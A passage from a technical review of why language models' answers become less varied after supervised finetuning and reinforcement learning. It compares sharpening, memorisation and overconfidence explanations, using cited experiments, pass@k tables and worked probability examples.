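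This is the clearest case of narrowing from self-training, but its cause is uncertain. A yes-or-no filter does not by itself favour common solutions over rare ones. If a model gives two responses probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and the filter approves both, they stay in the ratio 5 to 3. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and so discarded them, which would produce the fall at large k. Some of the gain at small k came not from reasoning but from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learning, in the first round, to put their answers in the required format.

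Self-judgement also fails on some tasks. On trivia questions, the gap was below 1 point for every Qwen-2 model tested, presumably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models had a real gap. For Qwen-2-72B it was 17 points, compared with an original accuracy of 9%. Without a gap, selection won't improve accuracy, but it could still narrow the output towards the answers the model rates highly.

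### Narrowing without any selection

A model can lose variety even if it trains on all its samples and prefers none of them. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of self-distillation in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. At each step, the model trains on responses drawn from its current version. On average the update is zero, because the samples come from the distribution the model is learning to match. Each update still moves the model a little, because a small batch never represents that distribution exactly.

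Suppose a model gives two responses with probability 0.5 each, and chance shifts the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, favouring each response equally often. The average probability of each response is still 0.5, but entropy drops from 0.693 to 0.673 nats whichever response is favoured. The next step samples from the shifted model, so the probabilities have no tendency to return to 0.5.

Huang, Yan and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls at each step, as long as entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every possible update. (A concave function curves downwards, so its average over several points is below its value at the average point.) The argument depends on the spread of the updates, not their sign, so it still holds if every response gets a reward of −1 and training makes each sampled response less likely. In that case, entropy rises in most steps because common responses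 receive most of the penalties, but occasional large drops outweigh the increases. The researchers observed this pattern when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on GSM8K.

The concavity condition limits where the theorem applies. In a model that chooses between two responses with a single adjustable score, the condition holds only while the more likely response has a probability below about 0.82. Above that, small random updates raise entropy on average. The theorem therefore explains how narrowing starts better than it explains how a model becomes nearly certain.

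Random drift may explain part of the narrowing in self-training and RL, but it doesn't apply to ordinary SFT, which lacks the feedback that drives it. The teacher traces stay fixed, so when one batch pushes the model too far towards some response, later batches pull it back.

### Selection and reinforcement in RL

RL adds a check on the final answer. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that two biases arise in a simplified version of RL. In this version, a program samples traces from the base model and gives the correct ones a reward of 1. All other traces, including correct ones it never sampled, get 0. Training then maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model.

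The first bias is in selection, because a correct trace with a higher base probability is more likely to appear in the sample and so to gain probability. With eight samples, a correct trace with a base probability of 0.3 appears at least once 94% of the time, and one with a base probability of 0.02 appears 15% of the time. The second bias is in reinforcement. When the sample includes all the correct traces, each gains in proportion to its base probability, so the most common ones gain the most.

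Only selection changes the relative shares of correct traces. If every correct trace gains in proportion to its starting probability, the ratios between them stay the same. Huang, Yan and colleagues similarly find that an ideal RL update with right-or-wrong rewards leaves the mix of correct responses unchanged. But suppose two correct traces have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.02, a ratio of 15 to 1, and the sample includes the first but not the second. If the reward doubles the first trace's weight, the probabilities after rescaling are 0.46 and 0.015, a ratio of 30 to 1.

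Gai and colleagues also tried a remedy based on their analysis. They lowered the reward for correct traces that were already likely under the model, and encouraged it to concentrate probability only among wrong traces. This raised both pass@1 and pass@k on several models, which supports the idea that the harmful narrowing happens among correct traces.

We can't tell from total entropy whether that kind of narrowing has happened. Huang, Yan and colleagues split total entropy into the uncertainty about whether a response is correct, the entropy of correct responses and the entropy of wrong ones, with the last two weighted by how often each kind of response occurs. They found that wrong responses had several times the entropy of correct ones. If wrong responses had 30 nats of entropy and correct ones had 10, raising accuracy from 50% to 80% would lower the total from 20.7 to 14.5 nats without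 making the correct responses any less varied.

### Does RL only sharpen the base model?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base and RL-trained models on mathematics, programming and visual problems, often with hundreds of samples per problem. The RL-trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points with 128 samples per problem.

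With that many tries, a model may reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces for the GSM8K problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. Of 25 such problems, 24 had at least one correct trace with sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the RL model solved.

To check whether RL had produced new kinds of trace, they calculated how probable the RL model's responses were under the base model. These responses resembled the base model's most probable responses, as sharpening predicts, but the comparison covered only two problems, with 16 responses from each model. Raising the RL model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped slightly but did not close the gap in pass@k, so RL had done more than lower the temperature.

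Later work disputes the conclusion more than the measurements. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem with a success rate of one in eight has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. Further training on it can't raise that score, but it can still make the model's responses more alike. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks only rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth epochs, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

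They also found that the RL model solved some problems the base model had failed in all 256 tries, although more problems went from solved to unsolved. Some of the newly solved problems may not reflect new abilities, since a model with a success rate of one in a thousand fails all 256 tries 77% of the time. A stronger result is that pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks when updates were restricted to problems on which all eight samples were wrong, so RL does not inevitably cause the decline.

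Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that exploration is restricted by the SFT that usually precedes RL. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied RL at different stages. On GSM8K, RL applied directly to the base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL applied after SFT raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. However, SFT had already raised pass@32, so the later RL had less to gain, and the two routes ended at similar levels. Their largest k was also only 32, whereas Yue and colleagues often needed more samples before the base model outperformed the RL-trained model.

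Part of the dispute is about what "sharpening" means. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through RL and found that pass@256 on GSM8K rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still call the process sharpening, because the base model could already solve nearly all the problems and its internal signals of reasoning mistakes hardly changed. Under that definition, a model can sharpen without losing coverage.

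A likelier solution is also hard to distinguish from a new one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL improves simple steps the model can already do, which makes long combinations of them possible. If a solution needs ten steps and the chance of getting each one right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of completing the solution rises from about 0.001 to 0.35. The base model could already do every step but would almost never have produced the whole solution. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), similarly reports that RL sharpens where the base model already succeeds and may add new behaviour near the edge of its ability. The evidence fits this view better than the view that the base model sets a fixed limit on what RL can achieve.

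### From the model's own traces to a teacher's

In all these cases the model generates its own training data. Most SFT on reasoning traces uses traces from a teacher, which the theory of sharpening does not directly cover. Minimising the cross-entropy loss trains the model to match the distribution of these traces. Training starts from the base model, but the target distribution does not depend on the base model's output probabilities.

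The base model in the earlier example gives three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a teacher gives the same responses with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, a student that matches the teacher perfectly has an entropy of 0.64 nats, close to the 0.67 that came from keeping the likelier of two samples. But the student's most likely response is now the one the base model was least likely to give. If the teacher gave all three responses equally often, the student would become more varied than the base model.

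Experiments confirm that a teacher's traces can teach a model solutions it would rarely produce by itself. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B finetuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces had a clearly higher pass@k than the original at every k they tested. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher's help on problems near the limit of a model's ability, followed by RL, raised both pass@1 and pass@256 above the base model's. A higher pass@k is hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT only picks out answers the base model already tended to give, though it does not rule out some loss of variety.

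Huang, Yan and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to imitate a much stronger model in two ways. SFT on the teacher's traces raised its average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 15% to 47%. When the student instead wrote its own traces and the teacher's probabilities guided the updates, the score fell to 3%. Both methods worked with a student that started closer to the teacher. These were single runs, but they fit the coverage condition, under which a model must already produce good samples to learn from its own traces but not to learn from a teacher's through SFT.

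The sharpening explanation can apply to traces from a teacher model if one of two assumptions holds. The first is that the base model already assigns high probability to most of the teacher's traces, perhaps because both models learned from similar text. Training on them would then resemble training on the base model's own best samples. Researchers can check this assumption by comparing the base model's probability for the teacher's traces with its probability for its own. The second assumption is that SFT mainly brings out skills the base model already has, so a trace teaches the model which of its existing methods to use.

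A third possibility is that the student inherits a narrow distribution from its teacher. A teacher that has been through RL may have few ways to solve a problem, and its students will copy them. In that case, RL would have sharpened the teacher, and the student would only be imitating it. Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that the variety of the traces matters. SFT on about 23 solutions per problem gave a higher pass@8 and pass@32 on GSM8K than RL, while SFT on one solution per problem only roughly matched RL. The dataset with more solutions per problem was also much larger, so variety may not be the only reason.

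### Predictions

Applied to ordinary SFT, the sharpening explanation makes several predictions:

- The method that dominates after SFT should be the one that the base model used most or rated highest, even when the training traces favour another.
- If two teachers use different methods, students trained from the same base model should still end up with similar preferences.
- The finetuned model's responses should have a high probability under the base model. The two problems that Yue and colleagues examined support this for RL, but not for SFT on a teacher's traces.
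- Accuracy should rise on problems where the base model's favourite answer is right and fall where it is wrong. Dang and colleagues found that success rates moved towards 0 and 1, which fits, but so would any process that makes a model settle on one answer.
- SFT should narrow the model even if no training text ever repeats.
- Problems that the base model can't solve in a very large number of tries should stay unsolved. The model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces counts against this, since its pass@k stayed above the base model's throughout.

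## The memorisation explanation

According to the memorisation explanation, answers become less varied because of the training texts, not because of what the base model already tended to write. This explanation is more natural when the traces come from a teacher, since they may be unlike anything the base model would write. However, researchers use "memorisation" to mean at least three different things, and evidence for one isn't always evidence for the others.

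### Three meanings of memorisation

Chu and colleagues define memorisation in the strictest sense, as a model's capacity to generate near-exact copies of training examples when prompted. Researchers can test for this by searching the training set for long runs of words from the model's responses.

Memorisation can also mean, more loosely, that a model fails when the rules change. A model that has learned that a king is worth 10 may still treat it as 10 when the prompt says 13. It hasn't copied any text, and it may do well on hands of cards it has never seen, as long as the old rule holds. Researchers usually measure this kind of memorisation by accuracy on an out-of-distribution test. Chu and colleagues' experiments do this too, although their definition describes copying.

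Memorisation can also mean a close fit to the training tokens. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) measure token accuracy, which is how often a model's most probable next token is the one in the training trace. They call a score of nearly 100% full memorisation. For a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, token accuracy was 75.7% after one pass over 51,200 examples and 98.0% after 16 passes over 3,200 examples.

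High token accuracy is easier to reach than copying a trace, because the model sees the correct text up to each token it predicts. If a model with 98% token accuracy writes a trace by itself, always choosing its most probable token, it will depart from the training trace after about 50 tokens on average, assuming its errors are spread evenly. High token accuracy also doesn't imply failure on new problems, since the Olmo model's accuracy on them rose along with its token accuracy.

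### SFT and RL under changed rules

Chu and colleagues started with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that takes text and images as input, and gave it a first round of SFT. They then trained one copy of that checkpoint with more SFT on expert responses and another with RL that rewarded correct outcomes, using the same amount of computation for each.

The experiments used two tasks. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model gets four cards and must write an equation that makes 24, using each card's number exactly once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the changed-rule test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of these cards. In V-IRL, a navigation task, the model follows written directions along real city routes and picks one action at a time. During training it turns by compass direction, such as north or southeast. In the changed-rule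 test it must choose from left, right, slightly left and slightly right. In both tasks the prompt includes the current rule, and each task has a text version and an image version.

Two other tests kept the rules the same but changed the images. In one, a model trained on cards with black suits had to play with red suits. In the other, a model trained on New York routes had to navigate 18 routes in nine cities.

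| Test | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, new values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, new values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, new directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, new directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards, red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

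SFT lowered accuracy in every row and RL raised it. The figures for new directions measure accuracy on single steps, and completing a whole route is much harder. With images, neither model completed more than 1% of routes under the new directions. The last row corresponds to 3 of 18 routes at the start, 2 after SFT and 14 after RL, so SFT's decline there was a single route.

The most striking result is the fall from 80.8% to 1.3%, and one of the failures that Chu and colleagues print suggests how it happens. The instruction is to turn right to face northwest, and the prompt allows only left, right, slightly left and slightly right. The model answers "northwest", which seems to be the correct direction expressed in the vocabulary of its training rule. Their example routes all begin with a turn, and an episode ends after two failed attempts at a step, so a model that kept making this error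 would score close to zero even if it could navigate well.

The starting checkpoint had already gone through some SFT and still got 80.8% of steps right under the new directions, so the damage came from continuing SFT on a single rule.

The evidence from the card game is weaker. The example prompt for the changed rule gives the new values in its task description but still counts face cards as 10 in its output template. If the real test prompts contained the same contradiction, it may have caused some of the errors, although the RL model would have received the same prompts. In the image version, SFT also struggled under the training rule. Chu and colleagues tried ten more configurations, and none showed a rising trend beyond 30% success. The model hadn't learned the training task well, so memorising that task can hardly explain why it failed the test.

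RL models also had more practice at correcting themselves. In the card game, a checker reports each wrong answer and the model can try again, up to five times. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts during RL, accuracy under the new card values improved by 0.48 points with one attempt and by 5.99 points with ten. The SFT examples contained only correct first answers. To test whether this explained the difference, Chu and colleagues also ran SFT on examples with earlier mistakes and the checker's messages in the prompt. Accuracy under the new values still fell, and they concluded that SFT itself, not the data, caused the drop. But they added mistakes to the examples without varying the card values, so the experiment can't show what SFT on several rules would do. Researchers who later ran replications also dispute how far the conclusion extends.

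### What SFT contributes to RL

Chu and colleagues still found SFT useful. When they applied RL to the text card game without SFT, every run failed. The original model wrote long, unstructured answers, in one case a program to search all the combinations, and the checker could not find an equation to score. A first round of SFT taught the model a fixed output format, which made RL possible. Some narrowing therefore helps, because answers in a fixed format are less varied but easier to check.

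After too much SFT, RL could not restore a navigation model's accuracy under the new directions, which had fallen below 1%.

### SFT on long traces

The expert responses in these experiments were short structured records. For the card game, they listed the cards, their values and an equation, but not the trial and error needed to find the equation. Finetuning on long reasoning traces can give very different results.

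Yeo and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on QwQ-32B-Preview's long solutions to the 7,500 MATH training problems, and compared this with applying RL directly to the base model. Besides MATH and AIME, they tested the models on TheoremQA, whose questions require applying known theorems, and on a sample of MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
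|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.0 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 2.4 |
| RL only | 77.4 | 23.3 | 43.5 | 19.7 |
| SFT only | 84.0 | 24.4 | 42.2 | 38.5 |
| SFT, then RL | 85.9 | 26.9 | 45.4 | 40.6 |

SFT did better than RL on three of the four tests, and its lead was largest on MMLU-Pro, the test least like the training problems. A model that had only memorised solutions to MATH problems would not do this. Part of the gain over the base model comes from better formatting, since the base model scored 2.4% on ten-option questions, where guessing would score about 10%. The comparison with RL is also uneven, because SFT had help from a stronger teacher.

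How well SFT transfers depends on the traces. Yeo and colleagues compared long traces from QwQ with long traces they made by prompting an ordinary model through a fixed list of actions, such as breaking the problem down and reflecting on a step. They trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on about 200,000 examples of each kind, using the same problems. The model trained on QwQ's traces scored 54.1% on MATH and 32.0% on MMLU-Pro, while the other scored 48.2% and 18.1%. This would fit a weaker version of the memorisation explanation, in which a model learns the template of its traces and some templates are more useful than others.

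Models finetuned on short traces also scored lower. They stayed below 55% on MATH even when the data grew from about 0.25 billion to 1.5 billion tokens, and RL afterwards added almost nothing. Models finetuned on long traces passed 70%, and RL then added over 3 points. The models trained on short traces may have had too little variety left for RL to improve them, but Yeo and colleagues did not measure variety.

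Dang and colleagues cite Yeo and colleagues' paper in support of overfitting and memorisation, although its main results show SFT transferring to new kinds of problem. The paper does mention overfitting as a possible reason why RL alone failed to make Qwen2.5-Math-7B check its work more often. The model's earlier training may have included too many short, MATH-like solutions.

### Accuracy under new rules and variety

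The main gap in the case for memorisation is that Chu and colleagues measured accuracy under changed rules but not how varied the answers were. A model can pass or fail their test whether or not its answers vary.

A hand might contain two 2s and two kings. If kings are worth 10, both 2 + 2 + 10 + 10 and 2 × 2 + 10 + 10 equal 24. A model that writes each of these equations half the time has some variety, but it always fails when the rule changes and kings are worth 13. Another model might generalise perfectly to the new rule but have no variety, because it always writes the correct equation (2 − 2 ÷ 13) × 13.

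Reduced variety could be one cause of the low scores. A model passes a hand in the card game if any of its attempts succeeds, so a model that repeats the same wrong equation gains nothing from its extra attempts. Counting the distinct equations each model wrote would have shown whether this happened.

### One trace out of ten

Any argument that memorisation reduces variety has to rest on the training loss. Suppose a problem has ten valid traces, the base model gives each a probability of 0.1, and the training set contains one of them. The loss is lowest when that trace has a probability of 1 and the other nine have a probability of 0. The table assumes that those nine always share equally whatever probability the training trace does not have.

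| Probability of the training trace | Loss | Entropy (nats) | Expected distinct traces in 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 8.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.79 | 6.4 |
| 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 2.3 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All ten traces are valid, so pass@k is 100% in every row. Pass@k can fall on a benchmark only if the model settles on wrong answers to some other problems.

The narrowing in this example comes from the loss combined with the small number of traces in the training set. If the training set contained all ten traces equally often, the average loss would be lowest when the model gave each a probability of 0.1, and training would preserve the model's variety. If it contained only two of the ten, equally often, the average loss would be lowest with a probability of 0.5 for each, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats.

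### Reaching problems outside the training set

Researchers usually observe narrowing on test problems, for which the model has no trace to memorise. Copying the solution from a training problem would normally give a wrong answer to a test problem, so something else must extend the narrowing from training problems to test problems.

One possibility is that the test problems closely resemble the training problems. Dang and colleagues drew both from the same collections in their main experiment, so the model might solve a test problem by changing only the numbers in a memorised solution.

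Answers could also become less varied if all the training traces share a method. Suppose every trace sets up an equation, although other methods would also work. Each update that favours equations on one problem will probably favour them on others, including new ones. But if the traces used ten methods, each on a random tenth of the problems, a model that learned this even mixture would use all ten across repeated answers to a new problem. Its answers would become less varied only if it learned to pick a method from incidental features of the problem, which is closer to Nguyen and colleagues' explanation.

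Resemblance between the tests and the training data can't account for all the narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for runs of 13 tokens that also appear in the tests. For summaries, stories and open-ended questions, such runs covered at most 1.6% of the test text. Yet SFT removed 80% of the Think model's variety on the XSum summaries, the most of any task. It removed the least, 45%, on IFEval, a test of following instructions, although IFEval was one of the tests with higher overlap, which ranged from 7% to 30%. The search didn't cover the models' responses, so the summaries may still contain stock phrases from the training data.

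### Changing the loss to prevent memorisation

Li and colleagues connect memorisation and variety most directly. They argue that the cross-entropy loss causes "over-memorization" because it has no natural stopping point and keeps making sensible alternatives less likely.

Their alternative is called GEM, for game-theoretic entropy maximisation. Under cross-entropy, the logit of every token other than the training token falls in proportion to that token's probability. GEM replaces this probability with

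q(y) = π(y)^(1/β) / Σ π(y′)^(1/β)

where β is between 0 and 1. This gives common tokens a larger share of the reduction and rare tokens a smaller one. In the earlier four-token example, GEM with β at 0.7 subtracts 0.46, 0.31 and 0.06 from the other logits, instead of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. GEM's updates also shrink sooner. If the training token has reached 0.9 and a single alternative has 0.1, cross-entropy adds 0.10 to the training token's logit and GEM adds 0.04.

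Li and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-8B with each loss for three epochs on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 chat examples. All figures except entropy are percentages.

| Measure | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| HumanEval, pass@1 | 32.7 | 32.6 |
| HumanEval, pass@100 | 75.5 | 82.5 |
| GSM8K, greedy decoding | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| GSM8K, majority of 16 | 67.3 | 69.5 |
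| GSM8K, pass@16 | 88.8 | 91.1 |

GEM kept single-try accuracy about the same and improved the results of repeated sampling, especially for code. The amount of protection also mattered on chat questions, where a reward model picked the best of 32 responses and compared it with GPT-4's. The win rate was 47.3% with cross-entropy and 47.5% with GEM at β = 1, where the two methods should be equivalent. It rose steadily to 50.4% as β fell to 0.7.

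These results show that a gentler loss preserves variety, but Li and colleagues did not measure how much text the models copied. Two common remedies for overfitting, weight decay and random noise in the input embeddings, barely affected variety, with entropies of 0.41 and 0.43. If overfitting were the cause, we might expect them to preserve variety, although Li and colleagues argue that weight decay is poorly suited to this kind of network.

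The loss of variety that GEM was meant to prevent was also small. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average embedding distance between responses was 14.2 for the base model, 13.9 after ordinary SFT and 15.4 after GEM. The base model's prompt included five examples, which probably made its responses more alike and so hid some of the loss.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, prove that GEM's updates are the same as those of a cross-entropy loss with a different temperature. If training reached the lowest possible loss, GEM would produce the same distribution as ordinary SFT sampled at a temperature of 1/β. With one trace per problem, both losses would then give that trace a probability of 1, and no temperature could restore the alternatives. GEM therefore helps because training stops well before that point. This fits the memorisation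 explanation, but it fits at least as well with the view that the cross-entropy loss makes the model too certain.

Klypa and Cherednichenko argue instead that answers lose variety because the model neglects rare patterns in the finetuning data and forgets some of what it learned before. A model that had memorised all its training texts would reproduce the rare patterns too, so neglecting them is almost the opposite of copying.

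### A theory of learned co-occurrences

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, offer a mathematical account of why SFT memorises. They treat planning as finding a path through a graph, which is a set of points joined by one-way links. Each training text gives a start, a target and a path between them. They assume that the model's choice of next point depends only on the current point and the target, and their experiments with a small transformer support this. The model that best fits the training data then satisfies

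π(next is k | target i, current j) = N(i, j, k) / Σ N(i, j, k′)

where N(i, j, k) counts how often the training paths to target i step from j to k.

Suppose the training paths to D that pass through A continue to B eight times and to C twice. The fitted model goes to B with probability 0.8 and to C with probability 0.2. It never goes to E, though that route is also valid, because that step doesn't appear in the data. If no training path to D passes through A, the loss doesn't constrain what the model does there. A person could combine a link from A to B in one path with a link from B to D in another, but the fitted model can't, because it has learned only which steps occur together with which targets.

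The theory gives a reason to expect poor results on new start and target pairs, and accuracy on such pairs did fall when Wang, Shen and colleagues continued SFT. It gives much less reason to expect a loss of variety, because the fitted model is exactly as varied as the choices in its training paths, and the experiments used ten randomly sampled paths for each pair. The paper's theorem about diversity collapse applies to RL. In the experiments, RL without a penalty for moving away from the starting model kept losing variety after reaching 100% training accuracy and ended with one path per pair.

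One observation does suggest that SFT can make a model narrower than its data. In Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, the SFT model only weakly learned some links that appeared in the training set, most of them rare. This resembles the neglect of rare patterns that Klypa and Cherednichenko describe. The evidence comes from a single-layer transformer, so it may not carry over to large models.

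### Predictions

The memorisation explanation makes these predictions, some of which apply to only one meaning of the word:

- The method in the training traces should become dominant even if the base model rarely used it.
- Two students trained from the same base model should end up with different preferences if their teachers use different methods.
- If the cause is copying, a model's responses to new problems should share more long runs of words with its own training traces than with another teacher's traces for the same training problems.
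- Several different traces per problem should preserve more variety than one. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) supports this. A model wrote a series of solutions to each problem with its earlier ones in view, then trained on each solution separately. This widened coverage on three code benchmarks. In a control with independently written solutions, pass@k for k of 100 or more changed by only 0.7, 1.8 and −3.4 points. The result would also fit any explanation in which SFT reproduces the spread of its training data.
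- Repeating a small set of texts should narrow a model more than the same number of updates on fresh texts.
- If the cause is fitting rules that don't transfer, the models that lose the most variety should also do worst on out-of-distribution tests. Repeated sampling from Chu and colleagues' models would test this.
- One trace per problem should narrow a model whatever the order of the steps. Nguyen and colleagues found an exception in a graph task, where pass@k fell when the traces ran from start to target but stayed high when they ran in reverse.

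## The overconfidence explanation: the training loss rewards too much certainty

Chen, Raventós and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training makes a model too sure of one answer per problem. If that answer is wrong, extra tries mostly repeat it. Sharpening and memorisation explain which responses gain probability, while this explanation is more about how much probability the favoured response gets.

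### Certainty and repeated sampling

Suppose a model can narrow each problem in a set to two possible answers. The answer it ranks first is right on 60% of the problems, and the other is right on the remaining 40%. The model gives the first answer with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q.

| q | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.993 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.996 |

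The best policy with one try is to give the first answer every time, but with eight tries it is to split the tries almost evenly between the answers. Chen and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the best level of confidence in the top answer, and both bounds fall as the number of tries grows. The proof assumes that answers the model ranks higher are at least as likely to be right as those it ranks lower, which was approximately true of their finetuned model.

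### Training on answers alone

In their main experiment, they finetuned Llama-3-8B-base on 12,000 MATH problems and tested it on 500 others. The model learned to give the final answer without a reasoning trace.

| Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

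With every epoch, pass@1 rose while pass@256 and pass@4K fell. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model behaved the same way. To measure confidence, Chen and colleagues calculated the probability of the model's greedy answer to each test problem. These probabilities moved towards 1 during training, but only a small share of the most confident answers were right.

Training on easy problems did the most damage. Chen and colleagues estimated how a further update on unseen training problems of each difficulty level would affect the test loss for 256 tries. Early in the first epoch, updates on problems of every level lowered this loss. Near the end of that epoch, updates on the second-easiest level no longer lowered it, and updates on the easiest level raised it.

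A model that answers competition problems without showing working is probably guessing much of the time, and 256 varied guesses will often include the right answer when it is a small whole number. Some of the drop in pass@256 may therefore come from fewer lucky guesses rather than from the model losing ways of solving problems.

### A loss based on pass@N

Chen and colleagues propose training directly for the number of tries, N, that the user will make. If the model gives the training answer probability p, cross-entropy is −log p. Their loss replaces p with the chance of producing that answer at least once in N tries:

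L = −log[1 − (1 − p)^N]

The slope of this loss with respect to p is −N(1 − p)^(N−1) / [1 − (1 − p)^N], and the slope of −log p is −1/p. Dividing the first by the second gives

w = N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / [1 − (1 − p)^N]

Each update is therefore the ordinary cross-entropy update multiplied by w.

| p | w for N = 1 | w for N = 8 | w for N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
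| 0.1 | 1 | 0.67 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.03 | almost 0 |

An answer with probability 0.5 appears at least once in eight tries 99.6% of the time, so raising its probability further barely lowers the loss. The loss is still lowest at p = 1, but its gradient nearly vanishes long before p reaches 1. Easy problems reach this stage first, which limits the overconfidence they cause.

Chen and colleagues trained models on direct answers, each for a different number of tries, N. Each model did best when the number of tries at test time was close to the N it was trained for. Models trained for many tries did badly when they had only a few, and the cross-entropy model did badly when it had many.

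They also adapted the loss to formal theorem proving, where a proof checker verifies each step, by applying the weight to single steps. With N set to 8, training stops pushing a step's probability much above 1/8, which leaves roughly eight options open at each point in the search. On MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, the best setting raised the share of theorems proved in about 4,000 tries from 37.4% to 39.5%. Pooling the attempts of five models with different settings gave 43.6%, compared with 39.5% for the cross-entropy model with the same total number of tries, so the models had evidently learned to find different proofs.

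### Results with reasoning traces

Because many traces can lead to the same answer, Chen and colleagues estimated the answer's total probability by sampling, then used the estimate in the weight. They trained Llama-3-8B-base on the worked solutions in MATH, using either cross-entropy or the new loss with N set to 64.

| Epoch | Loss | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% |
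| 1 | Pass@64 loss | 5.0% | 34.2% | 55.3% |
| 3 | Cross-entropy | 9.0% | 41.6% | 61.7% |
| 3 | Pass@64 loss | 8.3% | 42.6% | 63.1% |
| 5 | Cross-entropy | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% |
| 5 | Pass@64 loss | 7.8% | 42.8% | 64.3% |

Cross-entropy did much less harm in training on reasoning traces than in training on answers alone. Pass@64 fell by 0.8 points between the third and fifth epochs, about the size of the sampling error. Confidence in the most common final answer also rose less, as the explanation predicts. By the fifth epoch, the model trained with the pass@64 loss scored 3.4 points higher than the cross-entropy model at 64 tries and 2.1 points lower at one. These results support the explanation for reasoning traces too, but the most dramatic evidence for it comes from a model that answered without writing any reasoning.

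### Matching the loss to other uses of the samples

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, extend the idea beyond pass@N. If a method of using samples turns the probability p of the right answer into a probability s of success, their weight is

w = (p / s) × ds/dp

Setting s to 1 − (1 − p)^N gives the weight derived above. For majority voting, s can be approximated as the chance that the right answer gets at least k of N votes. With 16 votes and k set to 5, the weight is about 4 at p = 0.1, 0.35 at p = 0.5 and almost zero at p = 0.8. Training therefore concentrates on problems where the right answer could still lose the vote.

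They finetuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on MATH, starting every run with two epochs of ordinary cross-entropy. Optimising for success within 64 tries raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% and lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%. Those runs again used answers without traces. The majority-vote runs used traces, and their gains were smaller. The best model scored 26.2% with 64 votes, compared with 23.9% for ordinary SFT, each with a standard error of about 2 points.

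The weights also work in RL, where training for 16 tries raised pass@32 from 35.8% to 40.0%. However, they make training noisier, since a few examples with large weights can dominate an update.

### Why the probabilities keep rising

Dang and colleagues connect this certainty to an older result about linear classifiers. A linear classifier gives each point a score, s, which is positive if the point is on the correct side of a boundary. The probability it assigns to the correct label is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). If the boundary separates all the training points correctly, doubling the classifier's weights doubles every score and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise the loss. Dang and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Soudry and colleagues that gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit.

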